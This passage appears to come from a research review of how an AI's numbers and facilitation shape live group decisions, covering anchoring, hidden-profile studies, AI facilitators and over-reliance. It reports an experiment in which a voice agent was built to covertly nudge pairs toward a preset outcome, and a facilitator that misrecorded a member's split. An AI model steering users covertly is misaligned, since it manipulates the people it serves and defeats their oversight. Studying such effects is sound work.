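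Shared errors did not clearly make groups worse overall. Groups that saw them spent 21.7% of rounds clustered around a wrong value, compared with 16.2% for groups that saw their colleagues' real estimates, and this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.278). Part of the contrast between shared and separate errors seems to come from separate errors helping groups leave a wrong consensus. The harm from shared errors was clearest in the early rounds, when 21.5% of participants who saw them were close to their colleagues but far from the truth, compared with 13% of those who saw real estimates (p = 0.021).

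An AI's figure on a shared screen is a more extreme case than anything in this experiment. The members all see one number with one error, so there are no other errors to cancel it out. That error also stays the same throughout the meeting, whereas the computer in the experiment drew new errors each round. But a committee can ask someone to explain an odd number, while Salahshour and colleagues' participants could only exchange numbers.

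If an AI's figure typically misses by 20 thousand and each of the budget committee's five members gives it a weight of 0.5, showing them all the same figure adds 100 to the group's expected squared error. Giving each member a separate figure with an independent error of the same size would add only 20. The errors of five private assistants would not be independent, however. If they had a correlation of 0.77, like those of the three models that Spiro tested, they would add about 82, almost as much as the shared figure.

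## Does a number on the table crowd out what members privately know?

An AI's figure may keep group members from sharing facts that only they know, but the evidence for this is indirect. Forty years of experiments show that groups neglect such facts even without an AI. In two recent experiments that tested whether an AI can bring private knowledge into a discussion, AI facilitators changed how live groups discussed their facts, and in one, the groups also made better decisions. Neither facilitator gave its own estimate, so the experiments don't show how an AI's number affects the sharing of private knowledge.

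### Groups dwell on what everyone already knows

Researchers study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. They give each member of a group some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. They choose the facts so that the best option looks poor to any member working alone, and the group can find it only by pooling what each member privately knows.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members had the same two. The researchers warned all participants that the others in their group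 might have information they lacked.

When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose option A. When A's good points were split among the members, only 18% did. Discussion didn't help. In one version of the split, where every member's facts favoured the same rival, 25% of participants preferred A before the discussion and 20% after it. They also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most of them had read those points beforehand.

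Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. The more people know a fact, the more likely somebody is to mention it. Suppose each member of the budget committee who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that all five members know then has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of being mentioned, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is usually the wrong one.

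Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies with 4,795 groups. Groups spent much more time on information that all members had than on information that only one had (a correlation of 0.69, where zero would mean equal time). The correlation was 0.86 on tasks where nobody could prove an answer right, although only four studies used such tasks. Forecasting a project's cost is such a task, at least until the project is finished. Groups that discussed more of their private information also performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites another meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact.

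Financial incentives don't seem to solve the problem. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which members had a common goal and were paid for good choices, but the groups still chose an inferior option most of the time.

Mentioning a private fact may not be enough either. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues argue that people tend to stick to a poor first preference even when nothing goes wrong in the discussion, because they judge new facts in light of that preference. An AI's figure could shape that first preference, since de Wilde and colleagues found that an anchor shifts members' preferences early. A member who has settled on 100 thousand may hear about an extra cost and wonder whether the project needs it.

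Disagreement at the start helps a great deal. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had groups of three choose an airline pilot from four candidates. They first asked each person for a preference, then used the answers to form the groups.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
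| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 62% (26 of 42) |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. In one group that agreed, the members compared preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

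An AI's figure could push a committee toward that situation by narrowing the range of its members' estimates. But a narrower range may not shorten a discussion as much as agreement on a candidate does, since members who are 20 thousand apart can still see a reason to talk.

### How a figure could hide three unlisted costs

This invented example shows only how an AI's figure could do this kind of harm. The five members of a budget committee have all received the same papers, which list costs of 100 thousand. Three of them each know of a different cost that the papers leave out: 15 thousand for installation, 20 thousand for staff training, and 25 thousand for a permit. The true total is 160 thousand.

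If the members wrote down their own estimates, they would put 100, 100, 115, 120 and 125 thousand, which average 112 thousand. Averaging works badly here because each missing cost appears in only one of the five estimates, so the average includes just a fifth of it. The committee needs to hear about all three costs so it can add them to the listed ones.

Suppose someone asks the committee's assistant what the project will cost. The assistant has read only the shared papers and answers "about 100 thousand". The direct effect of this number is small. If every member gives it a weight of 0.5, the average estimate falls from 112 to 106 thousand. The greater danger is that the three members don't mention the costs they privately know about.

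Each member would have a sensible reason to leave out the cost they know about. The member who knows about the installation can't tell whether the 100 thousand already includes it. If the assistant worked from the prices of similar finished projects, it probably does, and adding another 15 thousand would count the installation twice. Each cost may also look too small to matter. If the assistant's estimates are typically off by 20 thousand, the installation and the training each fall within that error, and the permit is only slightly above it. But together the three costs come to 60 thousand, three times the typical error, and no member knows about more than one of them.

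Suppose each of the three has an 80% chance of mentioning their cost if the assistant gives no figure, and a 40% chance if it does. If the committee adds every cost it hears about to the 100 thousand, its budget will average 148 thousand without the assistant's figure and 124 thousand with it. The chance that it hears about all three costs falls from 51% to 6%. With these made-up probabilities, the added silence lowers the average budget by 24 thousand, four times as much as the direct pull on the members' average.

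The assistant's figure also adds no evidence, because it repeats what everybody has already read, but members may treat it as if it did. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of groups' trouble with hidden profiles to people's failure to correct for repetition. A member who has added up the papers and got 100 thousand may take the assistant's 100 thousand as confirmation that nothing is missing, even though both totals come from the same list.

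A figure could also draw out what members privately know. Somebody who wouldn't have thought to mention the permit may hear "about 100 thousand" and object that this can't include it. An open question such as "What will it cost?" gives that member less to object to. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether members can see what the figure covers. If the assistant describes the 100 thousand as the total of the costs in the papers, the three members know that theirs are missing, but if it offers the number as the usual price of such a project, they can't tell.

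### Two experiments with AI facilitators

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tested whether a facilitator can help live groups with a hidden profile. They put 1,475 participants into 281 groups, each with five decision makers, and gave every group ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a large sporting event. Across all 30 facts about the cities, counting each good point as +1 and each bad point as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But each member saw only about half of the facts, and the runner-up came first in every member's set.

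Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, and some had a sixth participant as a facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, which posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it. The researchers told it to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. It had no facts about the cities apart from what members wrote in the chat.

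Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts, on average, than groups without help, though they didn't send more messages. They also mentioned more facts than groups with a human facilitator. The AI seems to have helped mainly by drawing in quiet members, whom it often addressed by name. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of those without help.

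The decisions did not improve. The best city won in 31% of groups without help, 21% that saw the message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with the AI, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these percentages puts the AI's effect, compared with no help, between a drop of 23 percentage points and a rise of 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Most groups mentioned enough information to identify the best city, so too little sharing was not the main obstacle to choosing it. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen by adding up the good and bad points its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63% of the groups with the AI and 60% of those without it, about twice the share of unaided groups that actually chose it. Groups' choices also depended more closely on what members had said about the runner-up, which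 everyone's own facts favoured, than on what they had said about the best city. This fits Faulmüller and colleagues' argument about first preferences, but it fits less well with an earlier experiment by Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, in which the quality of groups' decisions depended only on how much private information they discussed.

A second experiment had a better outcome. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose a candidate for a university post. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, each rated "average", "good" or "exceptional". All members saw four of the ratings, and each member saw two more that nobody else had. Participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each received a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for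 that candidate.

A third of the groups had no help, a third had one AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and a third gave each member a private one. All the facilitators ran on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. After new messages, the system scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus, and intervened only if a score was high enough. The AI did not know the candidates' ratings.

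All three members voted for the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without help and 56.5% of those with an AI, whether it was shared or private. Groups with a shared AI also revealed more private ratings of the right candidate, an average of 2.3 out of 6 compared with 1.7 without help. Groups with private AIs revealed 1.9, which was not reliably more than groups without help, but they chose as well as groups with a shared AI, so more sharing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

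Some of it came from members agreeing more often. Córdova and colleagues do not report how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but their statistics on agreement imply the numbers in this table. Each row covers 46 groups.

| Facilitation | Agreed on the right candidate | Agreed on a wrong candidate | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private AI for each member | 26 | 11 | 9 |
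| One AI for the group | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Among the groups that agreed, 65% were right without an AI, 70% with private AIs and 68% with a shared one. So the AI made agreement much more common but hardly more likely to be right. The share of all groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 17% without an AI to about 25% with one, though a difference of three or four groups could be chance.

The extra agreement was mostly on the right candidate, so the AI did more than make people give in to one another at random. But in many of the groups that failed to agree without an AI, two of the three members may already have favoured the right candidate. In such a group, an AI that only helped persuade the third member would count as a full success. The bonus also encouraged the third member to agree, because a group that split two to one earned nothing. Every group could earn the bonus, so it can't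 by itself explain the difference between the conditions, but the AI's help may have had a larger effect on people who were already trying to agree.

### Why did only one of the facilitators improve decisions?

Chance alone probably doesn't explain such different results, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

One possible explanation is what the members believed at the start. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all five members of each group had facts that favoured the same wrong city. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, each member's facts favoured a different candidate, and one member's favoured the right one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' groups succeeded 7% of the time in conditions like the first and 62% of the time in conditions like the second. Córdova and colleagues also say the disagreement made their task easier. Yet groups without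 help succeeded about equally often in the two new experiments (31% and 33%), so the starting point didn't make one task much easier than the other for them. It may instead have affected how much groups could benefit from help. A newly mentioned fact in favour of the right option would have supported one member's existing view in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, but contradicted every member's in Alsobay and colleagues'.

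The two experiments also measured success differently. Alsobay and colleagues asked each participant afterwards what the group had decided and took the majority's answer. Members gave the same answer in about 90% of the groups, which left the AI little room to increase agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three votes were right. By this stricter measure, an AI could raise the success rate just by turning correct majorities into unanimous votes.

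Córdova and colleagues' participants also had a rule for using the facts. Once the ratings were in the chat, anyone could count them, and the AI's summaries listed each candidate's exceptional ratings. In the other experiment, members had to judge for themselves how to weigh "friendly and welcoming residents" against high humidity, so their first preferences could influence them more.

The AIs differed too. Only Córdova and colleagues' facilitator had instructions to argue against an early consensus. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but it warns that the benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find. GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4o. An experiment that gave both models the same task and instructions could show how much the difference in capability matters.

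For the budget committee, the most important difference may be what information the AI had about its users. Córdova and colleagues' shared facilitator did not have the ratings, but it had a list of which attributes each member had information about, so it could ask a particular member about teaching. An assistant given only the committee's papers has no information that a permit exists or about who has heard of it, so it can't ask a particular member for the permit's price. Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator had no such list either, but general requests to share information still brought out more facts.

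The summaries in Córdova and colleagues' experiment also differed from a cost estimate in that they were meant to begin with the number of attributes the group had discussed so far. Hearing that the group has covered five attributes reminds members that there are others to share. A cost estimate of 100 thousand gives no such reminder and may suggest that the list is complete.

On the other hand, a committee can use an unlisted cost more easily than a fact about a city's weather, because nobody has to weigh it against anything else to know how it changes the total. If a member mentions a permit for 25 thousand, the others only need to add it to the assistant's 100 thousand, provided they know that figure doesn't already include it.

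## What happens when an AI takes part in a live group decision?

An AI in a live discussion can probably change what the group decides, but nobody seems to have measured how much a number from the AI shifts the decision. In the closest experiment, AI facilitators repeated members' numbers while groups divided real money. In an older experiment, groups followed an AI's prediction more often than individuals who were given the same prediction, but it was a yes or no rather than a number.

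### Dividing $7,200 among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 879 people, in groups of three, help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group completed three rounds, each covering three of the charities. Members privately chose a percentage for each charity, discussed the split in a text chat for five minutes, and then privately chose again. The average of their final percentages was the group's decision. Participants knew that groups whose members agreed more would have more say over where the money went.

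The work consisted of two studies. One had 204 participants and compared three fast AI models from 2025 as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The researchers told the models little more than to help the group agree on an exact split. The other study had 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it detected a problem, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement. The order was random, and the researchers told both facilitators not to introduce ideas of their own.

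The table shows averages from the study with 225 groups. The agreement score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means all three members chose the same split.

| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
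| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. They had little room to do so, because more than half of the groups without a facilitator already scored 100. The result therefore doesn't conflict much with the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which an AI made agreement far more common in groups that often failed to agree without the AI.

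The facilitators seemed to change what some groups agreed on. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women, one of the nine charities, 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An even split gives each charity 33.3%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of a typical share. If all rounds had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the charity roughly $65 of the $6,281 the study gave away.

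Parisi and colleagues call this algorithmic steering, meaning a systematic shift in what groups decide, caused by the presence or behaviour of an AI. It can happen without any change in how much members agree, so a committee that agrees as much as usual may still have been steered.

### Did repeated numbers cause the shift?

Because the order of the rounds was random, a real difference between rounds with and without a facilitator would have to come from the facilitator. Whether the difference is real is less certain. Parisi and colleagues designed the study to measure agreement, and they describe their analysis of separate charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, and about one would reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance. But both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which would remain significant after a correction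 for 18 comparisons.

But the two shifts are not independent evidence, because both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If the groups in those rounds happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have lowered its share. The comparison also used only final percentages, so any chance difference in what members wanted before the discussion would look like steering.

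The p-values also depend on whether the test counted people or groups. Each charity came up in about 75 rounds per condition, which gives about 225 final percentages. But after a discussion, the three members of a group usually chose nearly the same split, so their answers contain little more information than one answer. If the test treated the three answers as independent, a reported p-value of 0.001 should be about 0.06.

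Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators caused the shifts by repeating members' proposals, which could make an unusual number more prominent and seem more legitimate. In the same way, a committee member's offhand "maybe a hundred" could become "Estimated cost: 100 thousand" in a summary. Their evidence is transcripts and common phrases in the facilitators' messages, such as "20 split" and "allocate 50". These show that the facilitators repeated numbers, but not that the repetition changed anyone's mind. To test that, the researchers would have needed to randomize which proposals the facilitators repeated.

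The shifts were larger for charities on which people's percentages varied more. But chance would produce the same pattern, because averages of widely scattered numbers differ more from one set of groups to the next.

Other details fit the explanation poorly. If repetition was the cause, the summarising facilitator should have had the larger effect, but the problem-spotting one did. That difference may be chance. Repeating unusual proposals should also push some groups up and others down, so it would lower a charity's average share only if the unusual proposals for that charity were mostly low. The problem-spotting facilitator may instead have changed the outcome by asking for reasons. It most often stepped in because members had agreed without explaining why, and such requests might hurt a charity whose work is harder to describe. In one group without a facilitator, a member objected that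 the women's charity was "too vague".

A transcript from the study of three models shows how hard it is to identify the cause. The group had to divide money among two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One participant, Bear, had given the animal charities 40% each. Another, Alligator, had given them 50% each and the orphans nothing, but added, "I can definitely change". Gemini, the facilitator, repeated both splits but left out Alligator's offer to change. Bear then agreed to raise both animal charities to 50%. Gemini proposed that split, and the group accepted it.

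Bear's message came nine seconds after Gemini's long summary and 17 seconds after Alligator's much shorter message. It looks as if the summary turned a tentative number into a decision, but Bear may have been answering Alligator.

GPT-5 mini went further and produced numbers of its own. In one group, it offered three possible splits among a rainforest charity, aid for children and aid for Sudan before any member had named a figure. One member picked one of the three. The AI then repeatedly averaged the members' latest splits and asked them to accept the result.

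Near the end, a member called Swan suggested "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest. GPT-5 mini entered 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan, so the average it showed the whole group was 45% for Sudan instead of 52%. The discussion ended four seconds later without anyone correcting the mistake. The transcript doesn't show whether the number affected the members' final choices, and the study of three models had no rounds without a facilitator for comparison.

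That missing comparison also weakens Parisi and colleagues' claim that Gemini increased donations to an animal welfare charity. The groups without a facilitator came from the other study, which had different participants, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

### Did participants like having a facilitator?

Parisi and colleagues report that participants clearly preferred the rounds with an AI facilitator. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the unfacilitated round (a correlation of −0.32). Many who chose a facilitated round said the AI made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the three members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal with a facilitator as without.

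Other results from the same study suggest a weaker preference for facilitation. Right after each round, participants rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 on average in all three conditions, and they felt slightly more heard without a facilitator (4.5 against 4.4). When participants explained which round they had liked best, the researchers counted 239 answers that favoured the round without a facilitator because the group already agreed. If each answer came from a different person, at least 35% of the 675 participants preferred that round and at most 65% preferred one of the two facilitated rounds, about what random choice among the three would produce. The preference for facilitation could be stronger if the count includes several remarks from the same person.

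Participants' opinions are a poor way to tell whether an AI steered their group. Someone in one group can't see that groups without an AI gave more to a particular charity. Participants also had no correct split to compare theirs with. A budget committee will eventually learn what its project actually cost, but usually long after the meeting.

### Do groups follow an AI more than individuals do?

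In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 92 groups with 93 individuals who had the same help from an AI. Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile included a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system that several US states have used.

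Everyone first practised alone on eight cases and learned the true outcomes, so they could see that COMPAS was right only 62.5% of the time. They then judged six more cases without feedback, either alone or in a group that had to agree through a text chat. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer. The researchers had planned groups of three, but so many people dropped out that 43 of the 92 groups had only two members.

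| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were no better at telling when it was right, since they agreed with it only 8 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 10 points for individuals. Groups clearly over-relied on the AI more, but they also rejected fewer correct predictions. These effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups and individuals.

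COMPAS was right on 56.7% of the cases in the pool, while people in a pilot study who judged the same cases without it were right on only 47.5%, so following it was reasonable on average. But groups that discussed every case did hardly better than they would have by copying COMPAS.

Part of the groups' higher agreement with the AI could come from combining votes, even if discussion changed nobody's mind. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of siding with the AI, independently of the others. A group of three voting by majority would side with it about 65% of the time. A pair would split 48% of the time and, if it settled splits by tossing a coin, would side with the AI 60% of the time overall. With the experiment's mix of pairs and threes, agreement would be about 63%, well below the 73% that Chiang and colleagues observed. If pairs always settled splits in the AI's favour, agreement would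 be about 74%. The calculation is rough because some cases were easier than others, but it suggests that using the AI to break ties could explain most of the difference.

In the chat logs, when two members of one group disagreed and neither could persuade the other, someone suggested, "let's just go with the machine". Other groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and some members cited it to support an opinion they already held. A bot opened every chat by stating the prediction, which encouraged this. But some groups never mentioned the prediction and discussed only the defendant's record.

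Groups could also reject the AI's predictions with confidence. When they overruled a wrong prediction, members rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.047 after correction). In one chat, a member thought a case could go either way and noted that the AI had predicted the defendant would reoffend. Another objected that this was only a second offence and the first was committed as a juvenile, and the group overruled the AI. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject an AI when one member has a strong reason to disagree, and follow it when members disagree but none feels sure.

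That would be a problem for the budget committee in the case of the three unlisted costs. Each of the three members knows of only one missing cost, so their objections may be too weak to make the committee reject the assistant's figure.

A group's makeup may also affect how often it agrees with the AI. Chiang and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each participant's predictions. Groups whose members differed strongly in how much these factors influenced them agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. However, only 13 groups were that diverse, and they were no more accurate than the others.

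Chiang and colleagues name anchoring as one possible reason why groups followed the AI more, but their experiment can't test this. Individuals saw the prediction just as early as groups did, so both may have been anchored. The experiment also recorded only yes-or-no decisions, which can't show whether a group moved part of the way toward the AI. A committee that disagrees about a budget can settle on a figure between its members' numbers without using an AI to break the tie. Pairs who estimate a quantity can also give another person's advice less weight than individuals do, because they are more confident in their first estimate. The result from COMPAS may therefore apply better to a committee that has to approve or reject a project than to one that has to choose an amount.

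COMPAS is also much older than today's AI assistants. In a more recent comparison, Natali et al. (2026) gave individuals and groups logic puzzles to solve with help from a simulated assistant similar to GPT. Both did better with the assistant, and it helped weak performers more than strong ones. But people can check the answer to a logic puzzle by reasoning, which they can rarely do with a forecast.

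### Does it matter how prominent the AI is?

People may be better at noticing that an AI favours a particular outcome when it speaks in a meeting than when they consult it privately. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied this with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair held three video calls of about 12 to 15 minutes each with Lisa, a voice agent that ran on GPT-4o. They had to make recommendations for a fictional school, such as which facilities to prioritise in its proposal for the first school on Mars.

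The researchers gave Lisa a preferred outcome for each discussion and designed it to nudge the pair that way without their knowledge. In one discussion, Lisa appeared at a virtual table with them and could speak during a pause. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until they invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, but each person could consult it in a private room.

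Participants questioned and contradicted Lisa more when it was in the shared call. One person's objection often prompted the other to object too. But they also felt they should be polite to it, and some held back because their partner was watching. Even pairs who agreed with each other often asked Lisa for a quick check, which gave it another chance to argue for its preference. Pairs who could send it away usually let it stay after inviting it in.

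In the private rooms, participants rarely argued with Lisa, and its influence went unnoticed. When one person asked about cooking as a way to bring pupils together, Lisa praised the idea and then suggested tracing where each ingredient came from, which suited its aim of teaching about global systems. Participants then chose what to report to their partner, and sometimes said that Lisa supported their side when it might not have. A committee member who privately asks an assistant for a cost estimate could be just as selective, especially if the assistant gives a range and only one end suits the member's argument.

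Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced their decisions did not differ significantly across the three arrangements. These ratings are weak evidence of Lisa's actual influence, since people can't report influence they haven't noticed. Every discussion in the study included Lisa, so there was no baseline for measuring how much the agent changed anyone's decision. Lisa argued for ideas and priorities but gave no numerical estimates.

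People may give less weight to a contribution if they think it comes from an AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents had to agree on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed to be AIs, although this reluctance weakened when the group contained many AIs. If the same applies to numbers, group members would be more likely to accept an assistant's estimate when the person reading it out doesn't say where it came from.

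### Has anyone tested an AI's estimate in a live group?

In the closest experiment to such a test, an AI brought facts to groups making forecasts. For *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast 34 games. For each question, the researchers randomly chose half the groups to have an AI in their text chat. It followed the conversation, searched the internet for missing information, and posted short facts with their sources. The researchers designed it not to offer opinions about the outcome.

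The groups discussed either which team would win and by how much, or whether total runs would be above or below a bookmaker's figure. On the questions about winners, the AI reduced the average forecasting error by 25%, and groups with the AI picked the right team 76% of the time, compared with 60% without it. The AI made no significant difference to forecasts of total runs, which were right 41% of the time with it and 45% without it.

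Schumann and colleagues think the fans knew too little about run totals to use the AI's facts well. Another possible explanation is that the bookmaker's figure already reflects most of what an internet search could find, since bookmakers set it so that the total is about equally likely to fall on either side. Some of the winner questions had a clear favourite, so looking up facts could help more with those.

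The bookmaker's figure is an obvious anchor, and the question has the same form as the comparison Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make after spinning their wheel. But groups with and without the AI saw the same figure, and nobody then gave an open estimate of the number of runs. The experiment therefore can't show how strongly the figure influenced them.

One conversation shows how an AI can shift a group's forecast by mentioning a fact, without giving an estimate. The group doubted that San Francisco could beat Boston, and the AI pointed out that San Francisco's pitcher had done well in recent games. The group then favoured Boston only slightly, forecasting a win by one or two runs, and Boston won by two. The fact supported the losing team, but it may have brought the forecast closer to the actual margin.

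The experiment has some weaknesses. Three of its four authors work for Unanimous AI, which makes both the chat platform and the AI agent. The company's software also inferred each group's forecast from members' messages, so the result depends partly on how well it interpreted them. The AI clearly helped on one type of question and not on the other, but the difference between those two effects was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

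Still, the results suggest that an AI can make a live group more accurate by supplying facts instead of an answer. By contrast, the facilitator in the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues had no outside information, and it brought out more of what members knew but did not improve their decisions. For the budget committee, an assistant like Schumann and colleagues' agent would report what three similar projects cost and leave the estimate to the members. Those three costs could also act as anchors, but the committee would at least know what each number referred to.

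*An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025) describes sessions in which three human developers and two AI agents estimated how much work a programming task would take. All five gave a number, discussed their differences and estimated again until they agreed. This is very close to an AI stating a cost in a meeting. But the researchers did not randomly vary the agents' numbers. If the final estimate was close to an agent's, the agent might have persuaded the developers, or they might have reached similar estimates independently.

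To measure the anchoring index for a live group, researchers would have to randomly give some groups a low AI figure and others a high one, then compare their decisions. The experiment need not be large. Suppose groups of five hear an AI estimate of either $80,000 or $120,000, each member typically misses by $20,000 independently of the others, and the index is 0.2. The average decisions of the two sets of groups would then differ by $8,000. Decisions among groups that heard the same figure would vary by about $9,000, so the researchers would need about 20 groups for each figure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the groups' decisions varied twice as much, they would need about 80 groups for each figure, or 160 in all, which is still fewer than the 225 in Parisi and colleagues' larger study.

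## Why does an AI's figure go unchecked?

An AI's figure can go unchecked because checking it takes more work than accepting it, and because people who have been given an answer rarely admit that they don't know. Comparing the figure with a second AI's answer or with the group's own guesses is easy but less reliable than it looks, because the second AI may make the same mistakes as the first, and an AI that has received the group's guesses may return something close to them. Most of the evidence comes from people working alone or from AI models answering prompts, so applying it to live discussion is partly inference.

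### Checking costs more than accepting

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify its answer, and that most explanations don't. A typical explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the facts about a defendant that counted most toward a prediction of reoffending. That may make the prediction look reasonable, but it doesn't give people a way to check whether it is right.

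In their main example of a useful explanation, a person gets an AI's answer on whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can quickly see whether the path crosses a wall, accept the answer if it doesn't, and solve only the mazes where the AI failed. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

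Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, people working with the AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The difference may be overstated, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies' results were known.

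If an AI assistant estimates a cost at "about 100 thousand" and shows no inputs, members of a budget committee can check the figure only by estimating the cost from scratch, which is the work the committee wanted to avoid. They could check the individual items if the assistant listed what went into the total.

Even an itemised list of prices lets members check only part of a total, because every price can be correct while a cost is missing. A valid path through a maze, by contrast, proves that there is a way through. Members also can't verify a comparison of three suppliers if the assistant itemises only the cheapest. Fok and Weld similarly conjecture that a person who wants to know which of a maze's three exits is nearest would need to see the shortest path to each. Forecasts are even harder to verify, because the outcome depends partly on chance and on things nobody can observe yet.

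Fok and Weld connect verification to older research on when one member of a human group can convince the others that an answer is correct. The group needs a shared system, such as arithmetic, and enough information to solve the problem. The other members must be able to recognise a correct solution, and the one who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A cost estimate presented without its inputs doesn't give the group enough information, and a busy meeting may not allow enough time. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists working alone moved slightly further toward the AI's figure when they had only ten seconds. Group members may also leave the checking to one another, because whoever checks the figure does all the work while everyone benefits.

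Fok and Weld note that accepting a figure unchecked can still be sensible if the AI is far more accurate than the person. But a committee seldom has the records to tell whether this is true of its assistant's cost estimates.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

A committee that admits it doesn't know what a project will cost can wait for a quote. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which access to an AI made people much less willing to admit they didn't know an answer. The 3,132 participants worked alone on six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

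The researchers chose questions that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, which used recorded wrong answers from the same AI, the shares were 44% and 3%.

Wrong answers carried no penalty in those two experiments. In the other three, about half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The fifth experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as an assistant might post a figure to everyone in a meeting.

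| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third: advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
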